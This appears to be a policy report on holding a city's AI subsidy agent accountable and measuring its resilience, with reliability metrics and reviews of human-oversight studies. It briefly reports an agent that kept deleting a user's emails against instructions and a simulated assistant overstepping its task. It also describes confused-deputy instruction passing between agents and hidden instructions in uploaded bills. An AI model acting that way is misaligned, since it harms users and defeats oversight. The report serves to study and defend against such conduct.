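### Evidence, and who can obtain it

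Some evidence comes from the agent and some from the organisation around it. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AI and Ethics*, divide Australia's eight ethics principles for AI along these lines. They treat fairness, privacy and reliability, among others, as qualities of the software, which engineers can test or compare with good practice. They treat transparency, contestability and accountability as matters of governance. Testing the model cannot show, for example, whether the city employs an official with the power to reverse a refusal.

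Zhu and colleagues also distinguish a system's trustworthiness from people's trust in it. A survey in which 90% of claimants say they are satisfied measures trust, so it is poor evidence that the agent meets any requirement about how it behaves.

Some evidence needs judges, for instance to decide whether a letter really explains a refusal. Their verdicts are of little use if the judges disagree. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes minimum levels of agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The minimum is 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety or fairness scores, and 0.80 for scores used to decide on deployment or compliance.

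Judges can also agree with one another when the input they are judging is misleading. Caban cites an experiment in which an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. The simulations were also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. Caban multiplies the share of validity kept at each stage of a test, so a test that keeps 70% in the choice of tasks, 80% in the simulated users and 75% in the judging keeps at most 42% overall. The percentages are illustrative and Caban presents the formula as a heuristic, but it usefully shows that careful judging cannot make up for badly chosen tasks.

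Assessors can catch some of these faults by reading the raw records. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a check that compares transcripts of failed τ-bench runs with the written policy and the answer key to see whether the agent or the test was at fault. Assessors should also read some successful runs, because the agent that did nothing would be among them.

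Whether someone can check a requirement depends on what they have access to. A claimants' association that has only its members' letters cannot draw a random sample of decisions, and only the city can switch off its income register for a test. If only the developer can get the evidence for a requirement, everyone else has to take the result on trust. The most common mistake is to find this out only after signing the contract.

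### Three requirements for the subsidy agent

The figures below are choices that a real city might make differently.

| | Responsibility | Resilience | Ubiquity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | A household loses its subsidy and nobody can explain or reverse the refusal | The income register fails and the agent decides hundreds of claims on wrong data | The agent spreads to other decisions and repeats an error there before anyone knows it is in use |
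| Requirement | The agent issues no decision without naming an official who can explain it and has the power to reverse it | When the income register is down or out of date, the agent passes claims that depend on it to a caseworker; it resumes normal work within an hour of the repair | The agent decides only in processes that the city's public list names |
| Metric | Share of decisions whose named official, within five working days, gives reasons that match the record and shows the power to reverse | Share of affected test claims that the agent decides anyway; minutes from repair to normal work | Number of decisions from processes not on the list |
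| Threshold | At least 99%, with 95% confidence | Below 1%, with 95% confidence, for each kind of fault; 60 minutes | Zero |
| Cases | Random sample of a quarter's decisions, plus a separate sample of refusals | Claims sent during repeated staged faults | All payments and letters in one month |
| Evidence | Decisions, letters, records and the official's system permissions | Logs of the staged faults | Payment and mailing records, compared with the list |
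| Who can obtain it | The city, or an outside assessor with access to its files | The city and the software firm, or an assessor they admit to a test copy | The city, or an assessor with access to both sets of records |

The €500 limit cannot replace the responsibility requirement. In the survey by Paimann and colleagues, 95% of participants wanted a person to confirm any critical business decision, and interviewees gave spending above a set limit as an example. Such a limit protects the city's money, but a wrongful refusal costs the city nothing, so it never reaches the person who approves large payments, even when it is critical to the household.

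An agent could meet the main part of the resilience requirement by passing every claim to a caseworker. The requirement therefore needs a second condition, such as that the agent passes on no more than 10% of claims on ordinary days. The staged faults also need to vary, because 300 claims sent during one outage reveal little about what happens when the register works but returns last year's incomes.

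Ubiquity is harder to turn into a requirement because authors disagree about whether it is desirable. Golovianko and colleagues treated it as a benefit and counted the hours it saved. Paimann and colleagues also want agents to reach all of a company's applications and work across devices, and 40% of their survey participants put integration among their three most important principles. But IMDA lists the number and importance of the processes an agent supports among the factors that make its failure worse. Both views can be right, since copies of an agent that save time also repeat the same mistakes. Deployers will notice the savings without a requirement, so the requirement in the table addresses the risk.

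### What the three principles leave out

An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 produced ten principles for managing the risks of agents. They are least privilege (giving an agent only the permissions its task needs), traceable identity, auditability, validated deployment, adversarial resilience, multi-agent stability, runtime assurance (checking behaviour during operation), interruptibility, legibility and human oversight. IMDA's framework covers four broad areas: limiting risks in advance, keeping people accountable, technical controls, and responsible use by end users.

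| Concern | Ten principles from the Singapore meeting | IMDA | Paimann and colleagues | Australia's eight principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone answers for decisions | Traceable identity, auditability, human oversight | One of the four areas | Human control | Accountability |
| Faults and attacks | Adversarial resilience and several others | Technical controls | Reliability, safety and robustness | Reliability and safety |
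| Many places at once | A risk, under multi-agent stability | A risk factor | A goal, under integration | No principle |
| Fairness | No principle | A type of risk; an older principle that still applies | No principle | Own principle |
| Privacy | No principle | Covered under data breaches and user consent | Own principle | Own principle, with security |
| Contestability | No principle | A contact for users unhappy with a decision | No principle | Own principle |

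Auditability means that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify what the agent did. It is close to responsibility but not the same, since the city could keep a flawless record of the agent's actions and still have no official who must answer for them.

The gaps partly reflect the purpose of each list. The ten principles cover only risks specific to agents, which probably explains why they omit fairness, since bias is a familiar problem of the underlying models. Paimann and colleagues consulted a small, partly self-selected group of users and experts. People who work with an agent want to be able to stop it, but the people it makes decisions about, who were not consulted, want to be able to challenge those decisions.

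One test of whether a concern needs its own principle is whether an agent could meet every requirement under the existing principles and still do the harm. By this test, fairness needs its own principle, because the subsidy agent could refuse claimants with foreign surnames more often while naming an official in every letter, handling every fault correctly and deciding only in listed processes. IMDA gives the payment of grants as an example of where agents may act unfairly. The city could count unequal treatment as unacceptable behaviour under the resilience principle, but it would then look for unequal treatment only during faults and attacks.

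Privacy needs its own principle for the same reason. Google and Singaporean government agencies tested an agent that helped citizens apply for social assistance. IMDA reports that in a significant number of cases the agent included personal details that the application did not need. Its recorded reasoning showed that it sometimes considered these details relevant, or assumed it had to pass on everything it had received. An official could explain and reverse the resulting decision, but the details would already be in the file. A suitable requirement would be that the subsidy agent never copies health information into the payment record. An assessor could plant such information in 300 test claims and search the payment records for it.

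Whether contestability needs its own principle is less clear. Under Australia's principle, people should have a timely way to challenge an AI system's use or output. The responsibility requirement already gives a refused claimant an official who can reverse the decision, which is most of what a challenge needs, but it doesn't set a deadline for the ruling or prevent officials from reviewing their own decisions. A separate principle would make these points harder to forget. It would also overlap with responsibility, and two departments might each assume that the other was checking. Contestability can therefore stay under responsibility if the city adds a requirement, for instance that a second official rules on every challenge within 20 working days.

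## Designing for responsibility and measuring it

The subsidy agent has to name an official in every decision to meet its responsibility requirement. A programmer can easily add the name, but it is much harder to ensure that the official can find out what the agent did and on whose authority, and has the time and power to change the decision.

### An owner and written limits

In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend linking every agent to a named owner who oversees its configuration and behaviour. Owners must study an agent before they can explain it, which takes up a good part of an experienced official's working time. The arrangement can fail unnoticed if the owner changes jobs and the old name stays on the letters. It also fails if reversing decisions harms the owner's career, as it would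 if the city judged officials by the number of claims they closed per day. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts oversight as real only if people can override a system without such a penalty.

The owner also needs written limits to hold the agent to, and software outside the model has to enforce them because an instruction to the model is not enough. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. With outside enforcement, the payment system rejects an unapproved order for €600 whatever the model produces.

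*Provable Authority* (2026) describes one design in which the organisation keeps a single authority record, with numbered versions, for both people and agents. Before a payment, the software checks the record, reserves the amount from the agent's remaining total budget, and issues a credential that works only for that payment. When 20 copies of the agent run at once, the reservation prevents two of them from each spending the last €400 of the day's budget. The version numbers help the organisation answer a household that later asks which limits applied in January.

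Limits take up caseworkers' time, since every claim above them goes to a person. They also fail when they leave something out. For example, the agent could pay a €900 claim as two instalments of €450, so the city also needs a limit on the total per household. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems distinguish what an agent may technically do from what its user intended. This is difficult because organisations usually write down only the permissions.

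### Identity and delegation

Each running copy of the agent needs its own identity. If the subsidy agent shares a payment-system account with two other programs and three clerks, the records might show that "subsidy-office" paid €480 to the wrong household, but nobody can tell who or what sent the order. Reid and colleagues write that actions also cannot be traced to a person when an agent works for several people without recording whom each task was for, or when the organisation never linked the agent's identity to a person. They add that mature standards can already close these gaps.

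Agents are harder to identify than people. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that an agent may act differently each time it receives the same prompt, so its behaviour can't be used to identify it. The survey describes credentials that bind an agent to its human or organisational owner. According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), a third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for the action. The income register is one such third party for the city. Before releasing a household's income, the register would check a signed credential stating that copy 14 of the subsidy agent acts for the head of the subsidy office, may read the incomes of current claimants, and loses this right at 6 p.m.

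Delegation becomes more complicated when agents pass work to one another. Suppose the software firm splits the subsidy agent into a reader that extracts figures from bills, a calculator and a payer. The reader isn't permitted to make payments, but it can send the payer an instruction to make one, and language models tend to treat incoming instructions as legitimate. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each agent in the chain narrower permissions than the one before, and checking authority again at every sensitive action instead of once at the start.

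The city must also be able to withdraw authority. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that records who authorised whom as a graph. If the subsidy office withdraws its authorisation, agents that depended only on that office lose access, while an agent that the housing office has separately authorised keeps working. The review also describes designs in which an intermediary holds the passwords and carries out permitted requests, so the agent never has a password to leak.

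These checks add delay, and if the intermediary breaks down, all payments stop. One unverifiable agent in a delegation chain also undermines the verification of every agent after it, according to a formal result reported in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

### Finding the step that failed

Even complete records don't immediately show which agent made a mistake. Researchers study this problem with Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by multi-agent systems. For each run, annotators marked the earliest step that caused the failure and the agent that took it. In 2025, the benchmark's creators reported accuracies for finding that step of 25.5% on one part of the benchmark and 8.8% on the other, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026).

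*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the task. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built another benchmark from 220 failed runs and compared full records, which include every input each agent received, with records of outputs only.

| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
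| Zheng and colleagues, short runs (9 steps on average), GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% |
| Zheng and colleagues, short runs, Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% |
| Zheng and colleagues, long runs (29 steps on average), GPT-5.6 Terra | 68% | 36% |
| Zheng and colleagues, long runs, Claude Opus 5 | 82% | 36% |
| Chen and colleagues, full records | 66% | 30% |
| Chen and colleagues, outputs and little else | 54% | 17% |

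An official who relied on such a model would usually learn which agent had failed, but often not where in the run. Judging by the reported percentages, there were probably only 28 long runs, so 36% would mean ten correct answers, and the true rate could be between about 21% and 54%. Designers can draw a firmer lesson from the comparison by Chen and colleagues, which is to record each agent's inputs as well as its outputs. This takes more storage and puts households' incomes in the logs, where the city has to protect them.

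Zheng and colleagues also looked inside smaller models. On the short runs, a simple statistical probe of one model's internal activity found the right step 48% of the time, while the model's own answers were right at most 14% of the time. The probe had the advantage of training on labelled failures, and someone with only black-box access couldn't use it.

Part of the difficulty is that it is unclear what counts as the step that failed. Before discussing their differences, the expert annotators in Chen and colleagues' study reached an agreement of 0.72 on which agent failed and 0.64 on which step. The second figure is below the 0.67 that Caban proposes as a minimum even for exploratory work. The answer also depends on the rule for assigning failures. If one agent misreads a bill and a second agent, whose job is to catch such errors, misses it, Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the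 second agent, because the system could still have recovered until then. A city that wants to know why its agent misreads bills would need a different rule.

Replaying a run avoids some of these disputes. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the agent repeat a step several times and measures how much the outcomes change. If 90 of 100 replays of a claim end in refusal, but only five do when the reader processes the bill again, the reader's step clearly mattered, though it was not necessarily the original cause. *ReplayRCA* (2026) scores a diagnosis by whether changing the identified step repairs the run, and notes that a successful repair may not change the earliest cause.

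The city should use one agent where one is enough, because attribution is nearly solved for single-agent runs, according to *CoEvo-RSI* (2026). It should also decide who answers for the system before anything goes wrong. Reid and colleagues point out that harm sometimes emerges from many individually reasonable actions, with no decisive step to find. They suggest attaching accountability to roles the organisation has assigned in advance.

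### Stopping, reversing and appealing

Investigations take days, and a household may need its money sooner. The head of the subsidy office therefore needs a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the model following instructions, such as cancelling its credentials. Any agents it has started may keep running after it stops. Reid and colleagues recommend that the shutdown signal be passed down to all of them, and that every agent also have a time limit in case the signal gets lost.

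Stopping the agent is disruptive because people have to take over its work. If the city has kept only five caseworkers, each with seven hours a day for claims, they can decide 700 of the day's 2,000 claims at three minutes each, and the backlog grows by 1,300 a day. Officials will hesitate to stop the agent if that is the result. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving a share of decisions for people even while the agent is running, which maintains their skills.

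*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, proposes checkpoints that let people undo an agent's actions instead of having to catch every problem beforehand. The city could hold each payment until the evening and cancel wrong ones during the day, though everyone would wait a few hours longer for their money. Holding payments doesn't help households that were wrongly refused. The city can pay them later, but by then the energy company may have cut off their supply, so some reversals need compensation as well.

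The city will learn of most wrongful refusals only if households complain, and they can complain only if the letter gives them something to check. "The register shows a monthly income of €18,000" lets a claimant see the mistake at once, while "Your income is too high" does not. These figures should come from the record, because a model-generated explanation may be inaccurate. The letter should also state that an agent made the decision, and explain how to appeal and to whom. If the agent refuses 200 claims a day, 5% of those households appeal and each appeal takes half an hour, appeals will take five hours of an official's time a day. The greater danger is that people who are ill, busy or unsure of the language won't appeal.

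### Does human approval work?

In the survey by Paimann and colleagues, 86% of participants wanted a person to be able to intervene, override the agent or switch it off, but only 40% required that a person always remain accountable for what the agent does. The city's design requires a caseworker to approve every payment above €500, but recent experiments give reason to doubt how much such approval achieves.

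Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of whether people refuse dangerous requests from an AI agent. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers to work with Anthropic's coding agent, which asked them for permission to run commands. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

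Anthropic was justifying its decision to make the automated check the default, and the testers had less to lose than programmers normally would because they were not working on their own projects. But low stakes can't easily explain the decline from 17% to 5%, because the stakes were the same throughout. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

Yan's participants did better. They supervised a simulated assistant that carried out 18 actions in a day, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those seven. The short session and plain-language requests may have helped. The unwanted actions were also less dangerous than Anthropic's commands, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

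Professional decision-makers don't accept every recommendation either. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that judges in one study followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time and that other studies found frequent overrides. Overriding doesn't always improve decisions, though, and only a subset of judges in the review outperformed the algorithm. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers of court cases relied slightly too much on an AI system's wrong recommendations. Much of the evidence on oversight comes from artificial checking tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out, so nobody can say with confidence how well a caseworker would do with real claims.

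A caseworker needs enough time to review each claim. Suppose the city has two caseworkers, each with six hours a day for reviews. If 200 claims a day need approval, they have 3.6 minutes for each. If a cautious council lowers the limit and 1,200 claims need approval, they have 36 seconds. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that beyond a certain point, further requests make a system less safe, because they use up the attention that the dangerous case will need. A caseworker also needs an independent view of the case. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) criticises agents that present their work only in their own framing. A caseworker who sees the agent's summary but not the original bill can't notice that the agent misread the bill.

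One reply is that people should review policies and exceptions instead of individual actions. Anthropic's usage data offer some support for this, since its users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. The rejections suggest that users read the plans, but they don't measure how many dangers users catch, because some users presumably reject a plan when they want something slightly different.

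People who look at many cases can also see patterns. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a hiring system whose transcription software makes more errors with some applicants than with others. Someone assessing one applicant can set aside the system's score, while someone overseeing the whole system can notice the difference between groups and switch the scoring off.

Yan tested a version of this reply, with less encouraging results. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted behaviour than people who were asked to approve each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later, and they then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions. Every private-data action was unwanted, and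 a "never" rule would have stopped them all, but only ten of the 35 participants chose it. The group felt no less in control than the other groups. Choosing "ask" was understandable, since they couldn't know which cases would come up, but a policy that leaves the decision for later provides little protection.

Another weakness of reviewing only exceptions is that the agent has to recognise them, and it won't pass on a claim that it has confidently misread. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates food-benefit payments in the United States. When the AI system flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions met their target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 met it when they also reviewed ordinary cases.

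The city could sensibly have senior officials decide on rules, such as whether a landlord's statement can replace an energy bill, and have caseworkers review the 200 exceptions and 40 random claims each day. At three minutes each, these reviews would take 12 hours of staff time a day. They can't replace appeals, because a household that was wrongly refused needs someone to look at its own case.

### Measuring responsibility

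The figures below describe an invented month of 20 working days. The agent decides 40,000 claims and refuses 4,000 of them, and caseworkers review 2,000 payments above €500.

| Metric | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Complete chains | Decisions with every link to a named official ÷ decisions sampled | 291 ÷ 300 = 97% |
| Time to reconstruct | Time of a correct account − time of the request | Median 35 minutes; 17 of 20 within two hours |
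| Actions outside authority | Actions beyond the written limits ÷ all actions | 30 ÷ 200,000 = 0.015% |
| Override rate | Proposals that caseworkers changed or rejected ÷ proposals reviewed | 40 ÷ 2,000 = 2% |
| Planted errors caught | Planted errors that caseworkers rejected ÷ errors planted | 7 ÷ 50 = 14% |
| Appeal rate | Appeals ÷ refusals | 40 ÷ 4,000 = 1% |
| Reversal rate | Refusals reversed ÷ appeals decided | 10 ÷ 40 = 25% |

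A complete chain for this agent has six entries: the decision, the copy of the agent that made it, the version of the limits, the delegation to the agent, the official's name, and proof that the official held the post and its powers that day. If each entry is present in 99% of cases and gaps occur independently, only 94% of chains are complete (0.99⁶ ≈ 0.94). To reach 99% overall, each entry has to be present in about 99.8% of cases. The city's 97% is below the 99% threshold. Someone should also telephone a few of the named officials, because a chain can have all six entries and still lead to a person who has retired.

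To measure how long it takes to reconstruct a decision, the city can give 20 old decisions to a clerk who had no part in them. The clerk has to find out what data the agent used, what it did with them and who answers for the result. Reid and colleagues recommend measuring the accuracy of such reconstructions as well as their speed. Decisions that the clerk can't reconstruct must count as failures, because leaving them out would make the average time look better when records are missing. Many organisations couldn't attempt this test. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did.

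The city should report the number of violations by type, because the share of actions outside authority can look small even when the agent has broken a rule with a violation threshold of zero. This would be the case if all 30 such actions were payments above €500 without approval. The share also halves if the agent makes twice as many harmless database queries.

If software blocks some attempts, two rates from Yan's study are useful. The overreach-blocking rate is the share of actions beyond the task that the software blocked. The required-completion rate is the share of required actions that went ahead. The city needs both, because software that blocked everything would score 100% on the first. Someone also has to judge which actions went beyond the task, since the written limits don't settle that.

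Planted errors show whether a low override rate comes from a good agent or from careless checking. They also let the city estimate how many proposals are wrong. If caseworkers never reject a correct proposal, the override rate equals the share of proposals that are wrong multiplied by the share of wrong ones that caseworkers catch:

share of wrong proposals = override rate ÷ share of errors caught

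Caseworkers caught 14% of the planted errors, so an override rate of 2% implies that about 14% of the agent's proposals are wrong (0.02 ÷ 0.14). If they had caught 80%, the same override rate would imply that only 2.5% are wrong. The estimate is rough because it rests on fifty planted errors, and the true share of wrong proposals could be anywhere from about 8% to 29%. The method also assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. The city must exclude planted errors from the override rate and make sure that none of them leads to a payment.

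An appeal rate of 1% is also ambiguous, since claimants may accept the decisions or may be unable to get through. The city can have experienced officials decide again a random sample of 300 refusals that nobody appealed. If 15 of them (5%) turn out to be wrong, then about 198 of all 3,960 unappealed refusals would be wrong as well. Appeals would then have corrected ten of roughly 208 wrongful refusals, or about 5%. If the officials find no errors in the sample, the low appeal rate is reassuring. The city can also submit test appeals and count how many reach an official with the power to reverse a refusal.

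### When several companies each control a part

Suppose the company that supplies the income register's software changes a field from monthly to yearly income and mentions this in its release notes. The agent reads yearly incomes, such as €18,000, as monthly ones and refuses 300 claims in two days. The register company says it announced the change. The software firm says the city was responsible for its own register. The underlying model's developer says it sells a general-purpose product, and the city says it bought an agent that was supposed to work.

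Each of them may be partly right. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that no single participant in such a supply chain fully understands or controls the whole system. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues that auditing one component can't reconstruct harm that arises over many steps at several organisations. In this case the register delivered a correct figure, and the model correctly applied its rule to the number it received.

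*Agents of Chaos* (2026) concludes that under current designs responsibility can be neither clearly assigned nor enforced, and leaves open whether it should fall on the agent's owner, the user who triggered the agent or the organisation that deployed it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) takes the more cautious view that many legal duties already exist but are scattered across sectors and roles, so the task is to make them work along the whole chain. That seems the better starting point for the city, which decides on the subsidies and so must answer to the households, whatever its suppliers did.

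Contracts can then divide the consequences among the companies according to who could have prevented the fault. The register company could be required to give 30 days' notice of any change in its data, and the software firm to test the agent before the change takes effect. Such duties need technical support. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) describes an analysis of fourteen policy documents for AI coding tools. The analysis established what the contracts require but did not compare those terms with what the platforms can do. A contract may, for instance, require a customer to review every action on a platform that has no review function.

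The companies also have to share their records. Reconstructing a decision may take logs from the register company, the software firm and the model's developer. If each can supply usable logs for 95% of decisions and the gaps are independent, the city can reconstruct only about 86% of decisions (0.95³ ≈ 0.86). The city can require logs from the software firm, but that firm can't pass on the developer's logs if it has no right to obtain them.

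## Measuring resilience to faults, attacks and change

Even if an official can trace and reverse every decision, the city needs an agent that seldom makes decisions that need reversing, even when something breaks. People call an agent resilient for at least four reasons: it reaches the same decision when it processes the same claim again, it keeps working when the income register times out or a claimant words a request unusually, it ignores instructions hidden in an uploaded bill, or it soon returns to normal after a failure. An agent can do well on one of these and badly on the others, so each needs its own metric. Golovianko and colleagues understood resilience as how closely the agent imitates a particular person under stress, which none of these metrics measures.

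Several of the metrics come from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, in which Princeton University researchers adapted ideas from aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing. The paper does not cover hostile attacks or repair times, so metrics for those must come from other sources.

### The same claim again

Suppose the city sends one claim through a test copy of the agent ten times, and the agent decides it correctly nine times. If p is the share of successful runs, the outcome consistency for that claim is:

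consistency = (2p − 1)²

For p = 0.9 this gives 0.64. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. The city then averages the scores over all test claims.

The metric deliberately ignores accuracy, so two agents that both succeed in 60% of runs can score very differently. An agent that always gets the same 60 of 100 claims right scores 1, while one with a 60% chance of getting each claim right scores 0.04. The city could find out what the first agent's 40 failed claims have in common and send such claims to caseworkers, but it would not know which of the second agent's claims to send.

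A small number of runs inflates an agent's score. With five runs per claim, an agent that tosses a coin scores 0.2 on average instead of 0, because chance sometimes produces the same result four or five times. Scores are therefore comparable only if they are based on the same number of runs. Builders should also check which formula they are using. An early version of the Princeton paper gave an incorrect formula, which Lassiter and Bent still print in their catalogue. With five runs, that formula gives every claim with mixed results a score of about −0.25, whether the agent succeeded once or four times.

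Small failure rates compound when many runs must all succeed. If each run independently has a 95% chance of success, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.95⁸, or about 66%.

### Faults and rewording

To measure resistance to faults, a tester runs the same tasks with and without staged faults and divides the two accuracies:

fault robustness = accuracy under faults ÷ normal accuracy (at most 1)

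An agent whose accuracy drops from 90% to 81% scores 0.9, while one that gets 50% right in both conditions scores 1, so the ratio means little without the accuracy figures. The same calculation works for changes in data formats and reworded instructions.

Lassiter and Bent also list a stricter measure, worst-case success, which counts a task as a success only if the agent succeeds under every variation. Suppose the city tests ten claims in four wordings each, and the agent fails four of the 40 runs, each on a different claim. Its average success is 90%, but its worst-case success is 60%. Worst-case success is closer to what claimants care about, since nobody should lose a subsidy because of how they worded their claim.

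The usefulness of any such score depends on the faults used in the test. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* reports an experiment in which software disrupted 20% of the agents' calls to tools. Nine in ten of the faults were timeouts, error messages, rate limits or lost connections, and the rest returned incomplete, garbled or empty data. In the published pseudocode, the test software itself retries a disrupted call up to three times, with a 30% chance of success on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. If the experiment ran that way, only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021) ended in a fault that the agent had to handle, which may help explain why most models scored close to 1.

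The greater danger for the city is data that is plausible but wrong, such as last year's incomes, and none of these faults produced it. The changes in data formats were also mild, because they preserved the data's meaning, so an agent with a perfect score for handling new formats could still mistake yearly incomes for monthly ones.

### Does low confidence point to errors?

The agent can pass doubtful claims to a caseworker only if there is some way to identify them, and its own confidence might provide one. The Princeton researchers asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after every task.

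Suppose the subsidy agent reports 95%, 90% and 60% confidence on three claims it decided correctly, and 80% and 50% on two it got wrong. A correct decision can be paired with a wrong one in six ways, and the correct decision has the higher confidence in five of them. The score for discrimination, known as AUROC, is therefore 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. Confidence values assigned at random would score about 0.5.

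Calibration is a different property, which requires that claims made with 80% confidence turn out right 80% of the time. An agent that reports 70% confidence in every claim and is right on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but the city can't use that confidence to choose which claims to check.

The Brier score combines the two properties. In the version used here, it is 1 minus the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The five claims above score 0.79, only slightly more than the 0.76 an agent would have scored by reporting 60%, its overall success rate, for all five.

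### Violations and their severity

Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule. Severity is 1 minus the average weight of the worst violation in each of the remaining tasks, with weights of 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) and 1 (high).

Suppose the agent breaks a rule in 20 of 1,000 claims, with 16 low violations, three medium and one high. Compliance is 0.98. The average weight is 6.5 ÷ 20, or 0.325, so the severity score is 0.675. The two combine into a safety score:

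safety = 1 − (share of tasks with violations × average weight) = 1 − 0.02 × 0.325 = 0.9935

An agent with 26 low violations and nothing worse gets exactly the same score, 0.9935. If a low violation is a misfiled letter and the other agent's high violation is the deletion of a household's records, few officials would call the two agents equally safe. The weights treat one deletion as equal to four misfiled letters, and somebody has to defend that judgement.

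The severity labels also need checking. In the Princeton experiment, a language model scored the violations from 0 to 10. Its instructions placed the exposure of personal data between 6 and 8, a range labelled "high", but the researchers then converted scores in that range to "medium", with a weight of 0.5. An agent could therefore leak personal data and still have no high-severity violations on record.

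*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* excludes safety from its overall score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would otherwise get an excellent average. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) write in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that the severity of agent failures is often heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures are harmless and a few are disastrous.

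For example, one agent might underpay 800 households by €5 each in a month of 40,000 claims. Another might wrongly refuse €400 to each of ten households. Both errors cost households €4,000 in total, an average of ten cents per claim, but only the second is likely to get anyone's electricity cut off. The second error is also harder to catch, because a random sample of 300 claims has a 93% chance of containing none of the ten.

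Pan and colleagues recommend accelerated testing, which concentrates on the conditions where severe failures are most likely. Testers can run far more tasks than normal, corrupt the inputs, or make the surrounding systems fail. These tests show what goes wrong and whether the safeguards hold. Failure rates will be higher than in daily use, so the city can't use them to predict how often the system will normally fail.

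Testing is of limited use for very rare failures. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. To show that its system has fewer than one severe failure per million claims, a city would need to run about three million test claims without a severe failure. It makes more sense to block the worst actions with software outside the model and test that software.

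### The Princeton experiment

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The 165 GAIA questions require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each model attempted each task five times.

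Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while the overall reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Even the newest models often succeeded at a task in one run and failed it in the next. They tended to choose similar kinds of actions in each run but in a different order, which makes them harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled faults and new formats well, but several did markedly worse on GAIA when the researchers reworded the question.

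Calibration had improved in recent models, but on τ-bench the confidence of most models didn't show which tasks they had got right. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 had a modest ability to tell. So the city shouldn't rely on the subsidy agent's stated confidence to select claims for review unless a test on real claims shows that it works. The most common rule violations on τ-bench were wrong charges and refunds, which are also directly relevant to the subsidy agent. The newest models committed the fewest violations overall.

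Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability may come from how consistency is calculated. When an agent goes from solving a task 10% of the time to 50% of the time, its consistency on that task falls from 0.64 to 0. Progress on a hard benchmark can therefore look like stagnation. The τ-bench results also rest on few tasks, each worth almost four percentage points, and the researchers tried only one agent program per benchmark. These limitations don't affect their central advice to run tasks several times and report more than one number.

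### Newer models on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence on consistency. The benchmark has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants, and 18 models each answered every question six times.

For each question, the researchers calculated the chance that four tries drawn from the six would all be correct. If five of the six are correct, only five of the 15 possible sets of four are all correct, so the question scores one third. They then multiplied the scores of the four variants in a group to get the group's score. A single failure in a group's 24 tries therefore reduces its score from 100% to 33%.

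The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When all 16 tries in a group had to succeed, they averaged 86%.

| Model | One try | All 16 tries in a group | Expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
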